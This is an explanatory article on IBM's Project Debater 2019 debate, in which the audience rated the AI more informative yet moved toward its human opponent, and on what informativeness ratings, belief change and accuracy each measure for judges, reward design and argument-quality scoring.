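# When Judges Find an AI Informative but Unpersuasive: What Ratings, Belief Change and Truth Each Measure

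## What happened when an audience learned more from the AI but sided with its opponent?

Project Debater was an artificial intelligence (AI) system that IBM Research developed from 2012 to argue with people in live, spoken debates. It made its best-known appearance in San Francisco on 11 February 2019, before an audience of about 800. It argued for the motion that governments should subsidise preschool, and Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships, argued against it.

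*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the format, a simplified version of parliamentary debate. Both sides learned the motion 15 minutes before the start. Each then gave an opening speech of up to four minutes, a second speech of up to four minutes for rebuttal and further points, and a closing statement of up to two minutes. The system had no internet connection, so it searched a stored collection of about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence supporting its side. It added general-purpose arguments from a library that people had written or edited, and delivered its speeches in a synthetic female voice.

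Intelligence Squared US, a debate nonprofit now called Open to Debate, hosted the event and polled the audience on the motion before and after. The side that gained more percentage points won. CNN (2019) reported that agreement with the motion fell from 79% to 62% while disagreement rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan, who opposed the motion, won. The audience was also asked which debater had "better enriched your knowledge". *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019), an article in the London student newspaper Felix, reported that 58% chose Project Debater and 20% chose Natarajan.

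Project Debater cited studies linking preschool to better health, higher income and less crime, and called help for the poor a moral obligation. Natarajan accepted much of this but asked whether the money would do more good elsewhere. He described the subsidy as a "politically motivated giveaway" to middle-class families, many of whom already paid for preschool, and said some poorer families would still be unable to afford it.

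### Three questions for a judge

A judge is the person, or the weaker AI model, that evaluates an AI's argument or answer, so everyone who voted in San Francisco was a judge. A judge signal is any quantity an organiser records from a judge, and which signal the organiser gets depends on the question asked.

An informativeness rating is the judge's own report of how much an argument taught them. Belief change is the difference between what the judge believes before and after the argument, counted as positive when the judge moves towards the speaker's side. A verdict is the judge's choice of which answer is right, and an experimenter who independently knows the correct answer (the ground truth) can mark it as correct or mistaken.

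IBM and its host measured both ratings and belief change, and the two measures gave opposite winners. In the closing vote, the audience still agreed with the machine's side by 62% to 30%, so it sided with Natarajan only in the sense that it moved towards him. Nobody could check that vote against a ground truth, because the motion had none. "In debate, there's no right or wrong answer," IBM's Aya Soffer said before the event, in a report carried by Government Technology.

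Developers of AI systems depend on judges too. To train a model on human feedback, they have people rate its outputs or choose between them, and convert those judgements into a numerical reward, often by fitting a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its outputs earn more reward. An oversight protocol is the fixed procedure by which judges evaluate an AI's output, often to produce such a reward. It specifies who judges, what they see, what question they answer and how their answers are turned into a score.

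The choice of question matters because training improves whatever the reward measures. Rewarding informativeness ratings encourages a model to supply material that feels instructive. Rewarding belief change encourages it to move people toward whichever side it argues. Rewarding verdicts encourages truth only as far as judges can recognise it. Slonim and colleagues note that developers don't face this choice with board games, because a game has a clear winner that a training procedure can use directly, whereas a debate often has none. In San Francisco, a reward based on the knowledge question would have reinforced the machine's performance, while one based on the change in votes would have penalised it.

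### How firm the numbers are

Press reports give conflicting accounts of the evening. Slonim and colleagues give the opening shares, 79% and 13%, in the main text of their paper and the full audience vote in its supplement. The closing shares were 62% and 30% according to CNN, Felix and The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), an Agence France-Presse story that drew on IBM's own blog post.

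VentureBeat called the contest an apparent draw, reporting that 17% of the audience against the motion and 17% of the audience in favour had changed their minds. Those figures don't fit the vote totals. If they are shares of the whole audience, 17% cannot have left the opposing side, which had only 13%. If they are shares of each side, support for the motion could not have fallen below about 66%, but it fell to 62%. The reporter most likely counted one net shift twice, as a 17-point fall in support (from 79% to 62%) and a 17-point rise in opposition (from 13% to 30%).

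The reported informativeness figures differ less than they seem to. VentureBeat reports "more than 50 percent" for the machine and about 20% for Natarajan, while Synced reports almost 60% and 20%. Both are consistent with 58% and 20%. Government Technology credits Natarajan with enriching the audience's knowledge, but the same sentence then describes the machine's side of the motion, so the writer or an editor probably swapped the names.

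Government Technology reports that 416 people voted both before and after the debate, out of an audience estimated at 700 in Engadget's *IBM AI fails to beat human debating champion* (2019) and about 800 in Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*. On that base, support for the motion fell from roughly 329 people to 258, a net loss of about 71 people, or 17 points. That is well beyond noise by the standard in Epstein's *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, which treats margins under five points as dead heats at the Soho Forum, another debate series that polls its audience twice.

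The published figures are separate totals for the whole audience, so they cannot establish that any single listener both learned more from Project Debater and turned against its side. On the knowledge question, 58% named Project Debater, and 30% ended up opposing the motion. These add up to 88%, so the two groups need not overlap. Some overlap is very likely, but it has to be inferred. If the two answers were unrelated, more than half of the people who left Project Debater's side would also have said it taught them more.

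### The ceiling in before-and-after voting

Project Debater had few people left to convince because 79% of voters already agreed with it, as Slonim and colleagues point out. It could win over at most 21% of the audience (13% opposed and 8% undecided), while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. His 17-point gain was about a fifth of the voters he could win over. To gain as much, the machine would have needed to persuade about four-fifths of the voters not yet on its side.

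This ceiling explains why a popular side gains little, but not why support for the motion fell. At least 17 of every 79 initial supporters, more than one in five, must have stopped supporting it, whatever the undecided voters did.

Even so, two equally persuasive speakers could have produced that fall. If the same share *p* of each camp switched sides and the undecided stayed at 8%, support for the motion would end at 79 − 79*p* + 13*p*, or 79 − 66*p*. With *p* = 17/66, or about 26%, support would end at 62 and opposition at 13 + 66*p* = 30, which is exactly the published result. Each speaker would have converted about a quarter of the other's supporters, and Natarajan would have won because the camp he drew from was much larger.

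Distinguishing an even debate from a lopsided one requires a record of how many people moved from each position to another. Intelligence Squared has published such records for many of its events since 2012, and O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* analysed the results of 88 debates. In six of them, the side that won on points had done worse at converting people. The clearest case is a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. At the start, 57% of the audience were for the motion and 25% were against. The "for" side won over 44% of its opponents, lost only 26% of its own supporters, and took the larger share of the undecided. Its share of the vote still fell by one point, while the "against" side gained ten points and won.

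O'Connell found seven debates in which the "for" side began with at least 60% support, and "against" won six of them, though seven is a small sample. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, looked at 119 debates from the same host and found that popular opening positions tended to lose support, most of all on science and technology. But on economic and political motions, such as the one on preschool subsidies, a popular position was about as likely to gain support as an unpopular one.

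Natarajan's margin was also large. Drutman measured shifts among decided voters only and found an average shift of 10.3 points towards the winner. Support for preschool subsidies fell by more than 18 points on the same measure, from about 86% to 67%. The ceiling therefore weakens the vote as evidence that Natarajan argued better, but the vote still supports that conclusion. He probably was the more persuasive speaker that night, though the totals alone would look the same if he had only been as good as the machine.

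A developer who used such votes as a reward would have the same problem at scale. The same speech would receive a small reward from an audience that already agreed and a large one from a hostile audience, so the model would be rewarded or penalized for the side it had drawn. Dividing each gain by the number of people still open to conversion can create the opposite bias. When O'Connell tried a proportional count of this kind, sides that began with half the vote or more nearly always won.

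### The two debates of 2018

Project Debater had debated two other people in June 2018, at an IBM office in San Francisco and under the same time limits. It argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debating champion, and then for wider use of telemedicine against Dan Zafrir, another experienced Israeli debater. Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition* reports that, in an audience of a few dozen, a net two people moved towards Ovadia's side on space exploration and nine moved towards the machine's on telemedicine. The audience also voted on delivery and information. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely*, both humans won on delivery, Zafrir only narrowly, and the machine won easily both times on "knowledge enrichment".

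| Opponent and motion | Audience moved towards | Better delivery | Enriched knowledge more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia, space exploration (2018) | Ovadia, by 2 people | Ovadia | Project Debater |
| Zafrir, telemedicine (2018) | Project Debater, by 9 people | Zafrir, narrowly | Project Debater |
| Natarajan, preschool (2019) | Natarajan, by 17 points | No vote reported | Project Debater, 58% to 20% |

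The last column is the same for all three debates, although the audience moved towards the machine in only one. Three debates are too few to establish a correlation, and a shift of two people is negligible, but on this evidence the informativeness rating did not predict which way the audience would move. The pattern in the ratings apparently held beyond the public events. Noam Slonim, who led the project, told Amer, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that the system scored significantly higher than its human opponents on the knowledge question "consistently in almost all the debates". He gave no figures and was speaking of his own system.

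IBM Research's June 2018 announcement, *AI learns the art of debate*, reports that a majority found the machine more enriching than Ovadia, but it leaves out the vote on the motion in that debate, which slightly favored her.

### Rival explanations

The most obvious possible explanation is the machine's voice. CNN called it mainly monotonous, and TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019) mentions an irregular cadence and clunky transitions. A flat voice could plausibly hurt persuasion more than learning, since a listener can take in a statistic without warming to the speaker. Two results count against voice as the full explanation. In the telemedicine debate, the machine lost on delivery but still swayed the audience. And when people read the speeches without knowing where they came from, they still rated the machine's openings slightly below those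 of human experts.

Weak rebuttal is a better-supported explanation. The system prepared for its opponent by compiling claims that he might make, then listened for them in his speech and answered those it detected. It left unanswered any argument that it had not anticipated or did not recognise. CNN's reporter thought that its rebuttal seemed more like a continuation of its opening speech, with the best counter-arguments held back until the closing statement. TechTarget's reporter noticed that it largely failed to address the limits of government budgets, which Natarajan had raised several times. Ovadia had made a similar argument about space exploration in 2018. According to BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans*, the machine replied that it did not dispute that there might be more important things to spend money on, but that this was "beside the point". Because the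 motion was about subsidies, those competing priorities may have been the central issue. The machine lost support on both of its subsidy motions and gained support on the one that did not centre on public spending. This pattern fits the explanation, though three cases cannot confirm it.

Slonim and colleagues wrote in 2021 that humans still prevailed in debate. That is no longer true, since newer AI systems are more persuasive than champion debaters. Project Debater's voice and rebuttals were specific to that system, so any lesson that rests on them alone is out of date.

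The audience was hardly a neutral sample either. The debate opened IBM's own Think conference, on a topic IBM had chosen, and Engadget reported that more than a hundred journalists were in the crowd. TechTarget spoke to an IBM customer who had voted for Natarajan and a designer who worked on IBM products and had voted for the machine. The Irish Times noted that many IBM employees were in the room at the 2018 event and may have been rooting for their creation. Such loyalty could inflate the informativeness rating, since listeners could rate the machine highly out of kindness even if they voted against it, but it does not easily explain why the same crowd moved away from IBM's machine. Engadget also reported that top debaters from local schools attended, and people with that training may penalize an unanswered argument more than most listeners would.

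Listeners' assumptions about computers may also have raised the 58% figure. Slonim suggested to Amer that people who hear a machine quote numbers and specific facts regard the data as reliable because a machine is presenting them. The question did not separate this effect from actual learning. Listeners said only who had enriched their knowledge more, so a confident false statistic would have counted as much as a true one.

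The remaining explanation is that the dispute was more about priorities than facts. Most of the machine's evidence supported the claim that preschool benefits children, which an audience that was 79% in favour presumably believed already. Without denying that claim, Natarajan could win listeners over by making them doubt that a general subsidy was the best use of limited money. They could come to share that doubt while accepting every study the machine cited. After her own debate, Ovadia said of facts and figures, "I think they are important, but they're not everything." In debates between human speakers, too, people can feel they have gained something that a before-and-after vote does not measure. Robert Rosenkranz, the founder of Intelligence Squared US, told Drutman that he often met people who had voted the same way twice but felt that the debate had opened their minds to ideas they had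 not considered.

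## Can a reasonable judge learn a great deal and not change sides?

A judge can learn a lot from a speaker and still hold the same view without making a mistake. This is easiest to see if the judge's view is a probability. Suppose the judge gives a statement probability *p* of being true before the argument (the prior) and *q* after it (the posterior).

Belief change is *q* − *p* when the speaker argues that the statement is true, and *p* − *q* when the speaker argues that it is false.

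Entropy measures a judge's uncertainty in bits. If the judge gives one side probability *p* of being right, the entropy is H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the judge is certain. The information gained is the average fall in entropy, over everything the speaker might have said, for a judge who draws the correct conclusions from it.

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. If the judge instead states a probability *q* that the statement is true, the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², gives a finer measure, where *y* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that judges get the best expected score by stating their true belief. A judge who believes *p* but states *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,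 which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

### An adviser and an advocate

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 on statements that are true half the time. A neutral adviser looks into each statement, reports "true" or "false", and is right 80% of the time. A report of "true" is four times as likely when the statement is true as when it is false (80% against 20%). Under Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8. A report of "false" takes the judge to 0.2. The two reports are equally common, so the average movement towards "true" is 0. Either report reduces entropy from 1 bit to 0.722, an information gain of 0.278 bits. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

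An advocate, unlike the adviser, argues "true" whatever the facts are. A credulous judge, who treats the advocate like the adviser, moves from 0.5 to 0.8 every time, an average movement of +0.3. The advocate would say the same thing if the statement were false, so the speech carries no information about whether it is true. Because half the statements are false, the judge's expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 the judge would get by ignoring the advocate and staying at 0.5.

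| Speaker and judge | Belief afterwards | Average movement towards "true" | Information | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser, judge who knows the 80% figure | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.278 bits | 0.16 |
| Advocate, credulous judge | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Advocate, judge who knows the strategy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The credulous judge would not notice the difference, because their entropy also falls to 0.722 bits, as it does after the adviser's report. They have the same grounds for saying that they learned something, and an informativeness rating can only measure that sense of having learned. The definition of information therefore refers to a judge who draws correct conclusions, which makes information a fact about the speaker's words and the world.

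A listener's steady movement towards the speaker's side is suspicious only when something other than the facts, such as a coin toss, fixed that side in advance. The adviser's listener always moves 0.3 towards the answer the adviser names. This is not an error, because the adviser chose the answer after looking at the facts.

### Why a reasonable judge's average belief stays put

The zero in the first row of the table follows from a general result. If a judge follows Bayes' rule, their average posterior, weighted by the probability of each message, equals their prior. This is because the probability of hearing a message, times the probability that the statement is true given that message, is the probability of both together. Adding these products over all possible messages gives the probability that the statement is true, which is the prior. A judge who expects a speech to raise their belief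 on average should therefore have raised it already.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posterior beliefs "Bayes plausible" when it averages out to the prior, and prove that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction on it. Verdicts can therefore shift even though the average belief cannot. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor must report findings honestly but may choose what to investigate, and picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Incriminating findings then turn up in 60% of cases, and in those cases guilt is 50% likely, so the judge convicts. The judge's average belief in guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, but convictions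 rise from none to 60%, while the share of correct verdicts stays at 70%. The judge updates correctly throughout, so a shift in votes, like the one in 2019, does not prove that an audience reasoned badly.

A predictable shift in stated probabilities is stronger evidence of error. Suppose an organiser uses a coin toss to assign the speaker a side on each of many questions, and judges on average move towards the assigned side. Those judges are making an error if two assumptions hold.

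The more demanding assumption is that judges know the speaker's strategy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, and Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as a whole as concerning decision makers "who understand how information is generated". Listeners don't have that understanding of an unfamiliar AI. If it argues for either side better than they expected, they could reasonably move towards whichever side it argues for, until they learn how well it can argue for anything.

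The other assumption is that the prior is right on average. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* examines what a speaker can gain when the listener starts from different beliefs. In the adviser example, if 90% of the statements were true and the judge still started at 0.5, the adviser would raise the judge's belief by 0.144 on average, and all of that increase would be legitimate learning.

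People often fail to discount one-sided arguments even when they know the speaker's strategy. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students summaries of six legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the instructions repeatedly told them this and said that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background summary, so they were close to those of the advocate in the example. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. The one-sided readers also gave narrower uncertainty ranges, so they were more confident. Yet their predictions were less accurate than those of the two-sided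 readers if they had read the plaintiff's side, and no more accurate if they had read the defendant's. Asking people to rate the relative strength of the missing side greatly reduced the bias.

Withholding information also misleads people. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they received repeated feedback.

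### Turning the result into a test

A Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next belief equals the present one. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test language models without needing the right answers. They had each model reason step by step about a question, while a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the steps and assigned a probability to the answer at each one. They then fitted a straight line, Δ*b* = β₁*b* + β₀ + ε, where *b* is the earlier belief and Δ*b* is the change that followed. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive slope means that a model leaning towards "yes" tends to move further towards "yes" as it reasons, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

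The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Combining these with three system prompts gave 54 setups for step-by-step reasoning, and 51 had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the contested opinions, where nobody can check the answer. All three negative scores came from paper decisions under a prompt that told the model to stick to its existing view, which is odd because that prompt should have raised the scores.

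In forecasting, higher entrenchment scores went with worse accuracy. Setups with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 of a random guess, while those scoring about 0.04 did worse than guessing. He and colleagues concede that they did not establish the same link for paper decisions, where the "right answer" is a noisy human choice. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, none of the 18 forecasting scores differed reliably from zero, but 13 of the 18 paper-decision scores were higher than under step-by-step reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all six, and the study did not systematically cover models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The one such model it included, DeepSeek R1, was the least entrenched.

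The Martingale Score would not detect the credulous judge's error. It measures whether beliefs drift in the direction they already lean, whereas the credulous judge drifts towards the speaker. If every judge starts at 0.5, the starting beliefs don't vary, so there is no slope to fit. A related test would also miss the error. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that a Bayesian's expected squared movement equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*), a simpler measure of uncertainty. Both quantities are 0.09 for the adviser's listener and for the advocate's credulous listener, and Augenblick and Rabin note that their test can never detect an error in updating from 0.5. The test is useful in other settings. In a panel of more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified.

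Their algebra does suggest a test that would work. For a Bayesian, nothing known beforehand can predict the direction of the next belief change, including the assigned side, so an organiser can regress belief change on the side the coin picked. Any such test that uses the prior must allow for random error in the recorded beliefs, because a prior recorded too high by chance makes the next change look like a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both published tests to AI agents, handles this by using the belief from one step earlier as a stand-in for the prior. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) instead uses the martingale property to define when a model's beliefs stay stable as it conditions on its own earlier answers.

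### Four ways to be informed and unmoved

Opposing pieces of evidence can cancel out. If a judge starts at 0.5 and hears one argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 and another with a ratio of 1/4, their belief rises to 0.8 and then returns to 0.5. Two independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time disagree in 32% of cases, and each disagreement leaves the judge at their starting belief. Consulting both is still worthwhile, because before the judge hears them, their advice is expected to provide 0.46 bits of information on average and give an expected Brier score of 0.118. The judge has also learned two new arguments and could honestly rate both speakers as informative.

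A judge may stay on the same side because they already agreed with the argument. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a judge at 0.5 to 0.8, but it moves a judge at 0.95 only to 0.987. If the adviser had said "false" instead, the second judge's belief would have fallen only to 0.83, so neither report could change that judge's verdict. Measuring belief change in log-odds removes this distortion, because a ratio of 4 adds 2 to the base-2 log-odds wherever the judge starts. This requires judges to state probabilities, which a show of hands does not record.

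The third way is to discount a one-sided speaker, which a judge can do without thinking the speaker is lying. An advocate with a large archive will find a supporting study for almost any position. Suppose the chance of finding one is 95% if the position is right and 90% if it is wrong. The study may be real and new to the judge, but its likelihood ratio in favor of the position is only about 1.06, so a judge who thought the position 50% likely to be right should move to about 51.4%.

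Finally, facts may not settle a question of value. On the preschool motion, a listener could accept the studies the machine cited and still prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Experiments on political fact-checks have directly recorded this pattern.

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In September they gave 1,203 people from a survey panel and 2,983 from the online labour platform Mechanical Turk either an article about birdwatching or a news story about Donald Trump's convention speech, which had described rising crime. Some versions of the story added FBI statistics showing a long fall in crime. On a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a stronger belief that crime had risen, Trump supporters in the survey panel averaged 4.17 without the correction and 3.31 with it. When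 the story also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the figures, they averaged about 3.6, still lower than without the correction. The correction lowered supporters' opinion of Trump by 0.10 in one sample and 0.21 in the other on a five-point favourability scale, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

In the second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, Nyhan and colleagues showed viewers Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and gave a random half of them official figures showing that unemployment had fallen there. The figures corrected beliefs among supporters of both candidates, at least as much among Trump's. Five days later, his supporters were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate, but no less likely to vote for him.

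These samples were too small to exclude a slight loss of favour. But a voter who chose a candidate for many reasons can reasonably accept that one claim was false and keep the same preference. Trump supporters rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it contained the fact-check, although the fact-check made their own beliefs more accurate. A publisher that rewarded writers based on those readers' accuracy ratings would have penalised the version that corrected their beliefs.

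### Telling good reasons from motivated resistance

A judge may also be unmoved because of motivated resistance, which means rejecting evidence because its conclusion is unwelcome. Nyhan and colleagues tested for this and found evidence against its simplest form, in which Trump supporters would have kept or even strengthened their factual beliefs. They found milder signs of resistance when the campaign chairman disputed the statistics: Trump supporters then revised their beliefs about crime somewhat less than Clinton supporters did, though only in some comparisons.

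Even a difference like that is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) shows that, in a standard model of directional motives, every motivated reasoner has a fully Bayesian counterpart who ends up with the same beliefs after any evidence. One voter may dismiss a study because its conclusion is unwelcome, and another because they sincerely think such studies are often wrong, yet both give the same answers. Comparing how two groups react to the same information therefore cannot reveal which kind of voter is in either group.

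One remedy is to give people evidence whose reliability they know, so that researchers can calculate the correct posterior. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compared people's political beliefs with such a benchmark and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to it, contrary to the idea that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. Thaler uses a sharper version of the test, asking people for a figure that they think is as likely to be too high as too low, then giving them a message that the truth is above or below it. The message is designed to reveal nothing about whether its source is reliable, yet people still tend to trust messages that favor what they want to believe. The drawback is that real arguments seldom have a known error rate.

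Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoid this problem by varying the order of information. A Bayesian who sees the same items in a different order reaches the same belief, but someone with a motive will read later items differently if the motive comes first. Their first experiment told participants which party's politicians supported a ballot proposition, either before or after giving them reasons for and against it. The order made no detectable difference. Their second experiment assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition, then compared how likely each side was to say they would vote for it. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say so than those arguing against it. Among those who knew their side from the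 start, the gap was nearly 12%. Memory can also produce order effects, since people recall the first and last items best, but that would not easily explain why an effect appeared in only one experiment.

On this evidence, people who have to defend a position are more prone to motivated reasoning than people who only evaluate one, so the innocent explanations are more plausible for an ordinary debate audience. To check, an organiser would need each listener's probability before and after the speeches, and their answers to factual questions about what the speakers said. Listeners who reject the facts may be resisting them or distrusting the source, and the organiser can tell which only if the source's reliability is known or the order is changed. Listeners who accept the facts but keep their position may weigh them differently, and the organiser could ask in advance which facts would change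 their minds.

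## How do researchers score an argument, and do the scores predict persuasion?

Recording listeners' beliefs before and after a speech is slow and expensive. Researchers who need to score thousands of arguments therefore usually ask a simpler question, such as which of two arguments is more convincing, and treat the answers as a measure of quality.

Researchers came to need these scores through argument mining, the automatic search for claims and evidence in large bodies of text. For Project Debater, Slonim and colleagues defined a claim as a concise statement with a clear stance on the motion, and evidence as a single sentence that supports or contests the motion and gives some indication of whether a belief or claim is true. The system split its newspaper archive into sentences and indexed them by their words and by the concepts and people they mentioned. Given a motion, it retrieved promising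 sentences, used neural networks to rank them by the probability that each was a relevant argument, and classified each as for or against the motion.

A search like this can return more arguments on a well-covered topic than fit into a four-minute speech. The system removed near-duplicates, grouped the remaining arguments by meaning, and chose from each group partly by predicted quality. Training a model to predict quality requires arguments that people have already judged.

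### What annotators have to decide

In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) took short arguments from two online debate sites and paired those on the same side of the same question. Paid online workers chose the more convincing argument in each pair, or called the two equal, and wrote a sentence explaining why. The researchers instructed them not to judge whether the proposition was true.

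In *Are You Convinced?* (2019), Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues at IBM paired sentences of evidence from Wikipedia, sometimes on opposite sides. They told workers to imagine a conversation in which they could use only one of the two, then asked which they would rather use and which was more convincing.

In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), also at IBM, showed annotators one argument at a time. They asked, yes or no, whether the annotators would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion. One of their scores is the share of yes answers, with more weight given to annotators who usually agree with others. The method follows *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, for which Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) had collected about 6,300 arguments.

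Slonim and colleagues used a similar approach for whole speeches when they tested Project Debater. For each of 78 motions, they gathered up to nine opening speeches: one from Project Debater, two from human experts, and the rest from simpler methods, such as a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on debate speeches. Fifteen annotators read each speech without knowing its origin and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was "a good opening speech for supporting the topic". Project Debater scored higher than all the simpler methods and close to the human experts, though significantly below them. In a second test, 20 annotators per motion read an exchange of three speeches. On 50 of the 78 motions, they gave Project Debater an average of at least 4 for "decent performance".

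The annotators in both tests read text and only imagined being in a debate audience, which Slonim and colleagues acknowledge is a compromise. Nobody measured the annotators' beliefs about the motion, so their ratings are compatible with the live audience's move towards Natarajan.

| Source | What people judged | Judgements per item | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | 16,927 pairs of web arguments | 5 | Not reported |
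| Gleize and colleagues | 5,697 pairs of evidence sentences | 7 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Gretz and colleagues | 30,497 single arguments | 10 | 0.12 |
| Slonim and colleagues | Opening speeches on 78 motions | 15 | 0.24 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, κ = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *o* is how often two annotators agree and *e* is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reports the kappa for the speeches.

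All three values are low, but probably not because the annotators were careless. When Gretz and colleagues asked whether an argument was for or against the topic, agreement reached 0.83, so people understood the arguments in the same way and still disagreed about which were good. Averaging many answers helps only partly. When they split each argument's ten annotators into two groups of five, the two groups' scores correlated at 0.42.

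### What a quality score contains

In 2017 Wachsmuth and colleagues organised earlier theories of argument quality under three headings, which Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) set out in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*:

- Logical quality, or cogency, depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.
- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is the power to persuade a target audience. It covers credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language and arrangement.
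- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how far the argument helps to resolve the disagreement. It depends on whether the audience can accept the argument, whether it advances the discussion and whether it rebuts counter-arguments.

A speech can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Project Debater's case for preschool subsidies, for example, was arguably stronger on cogency than on reasonableness. Only effectiveness is about persuasion, and annotators have to estimate it from the text.

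To check what their single yes-or-no question had captured, Gretz and colleagues had three experienced annotators score 100 of the arguments on ten of the Wachsmuth dimensions, using a three-point scale. The best-rated and worst-rated fifths of arguments differed most on global relevance, which means providing information that helps people reach a conclusion on the issue. The gap was 0.72, followed by 0.64 for effectiveness. The check left out credibility, emotional appeal and three other dimensions, so any influence they had is unknown.

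According to Gleize and colleagues, a follow-up study of the Habernal and Gurevych data found that by far the most common reason workers gave for preferring an argument was that it had more details, facts, examples or reasons. The convincingness labels therefore partly measure informativeness, and are closer to the San Francisco audience's vote on knowledge than to its vote on the motion.

Longer arguments have more room for detail, and length alone predicts these labels well. Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky drew attention to length in 2017. Gleize and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer argument, and it matched the label in 77% of pairs in a cleaned version of the Habernal and Gurevych data. Habernal and Gurevych's two models, which used 32,000 linguistic features, reached 76% and 78%. The best later model reached 81%.

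The advantage disappears when researchers hold length nearly constant. In the evidence pairs that Gleize and colleagues built, the longer sentence exceeds the shorter by at most 30%, and picking the longer one works about as well as always picking the first. Gretz and colleagues capped arguments at 210 characters, and length then correlated with quality at only about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for their best model. Project Debater averaged 1,496 words across its speeches on the 12 highest-scoring motions in a set of 36, compared with 793 on the 11 lowest-scoring. Length was partly a by-product here, because the system produced little text when it found few relevant arguments.

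### Rated and measured persuasion

Designers of public campaigns often choose between draft messages by asking people how persuasive each one seems. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it advocated. They concluded that such ratings are useful for designing campaigns.

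In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe tested whether the higher-rated of two messages also has the larger measured effect, which is what designers need to know when choosing between them. The higher-rated message had the larger effect in 58% of 151 pairs, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected by chance.

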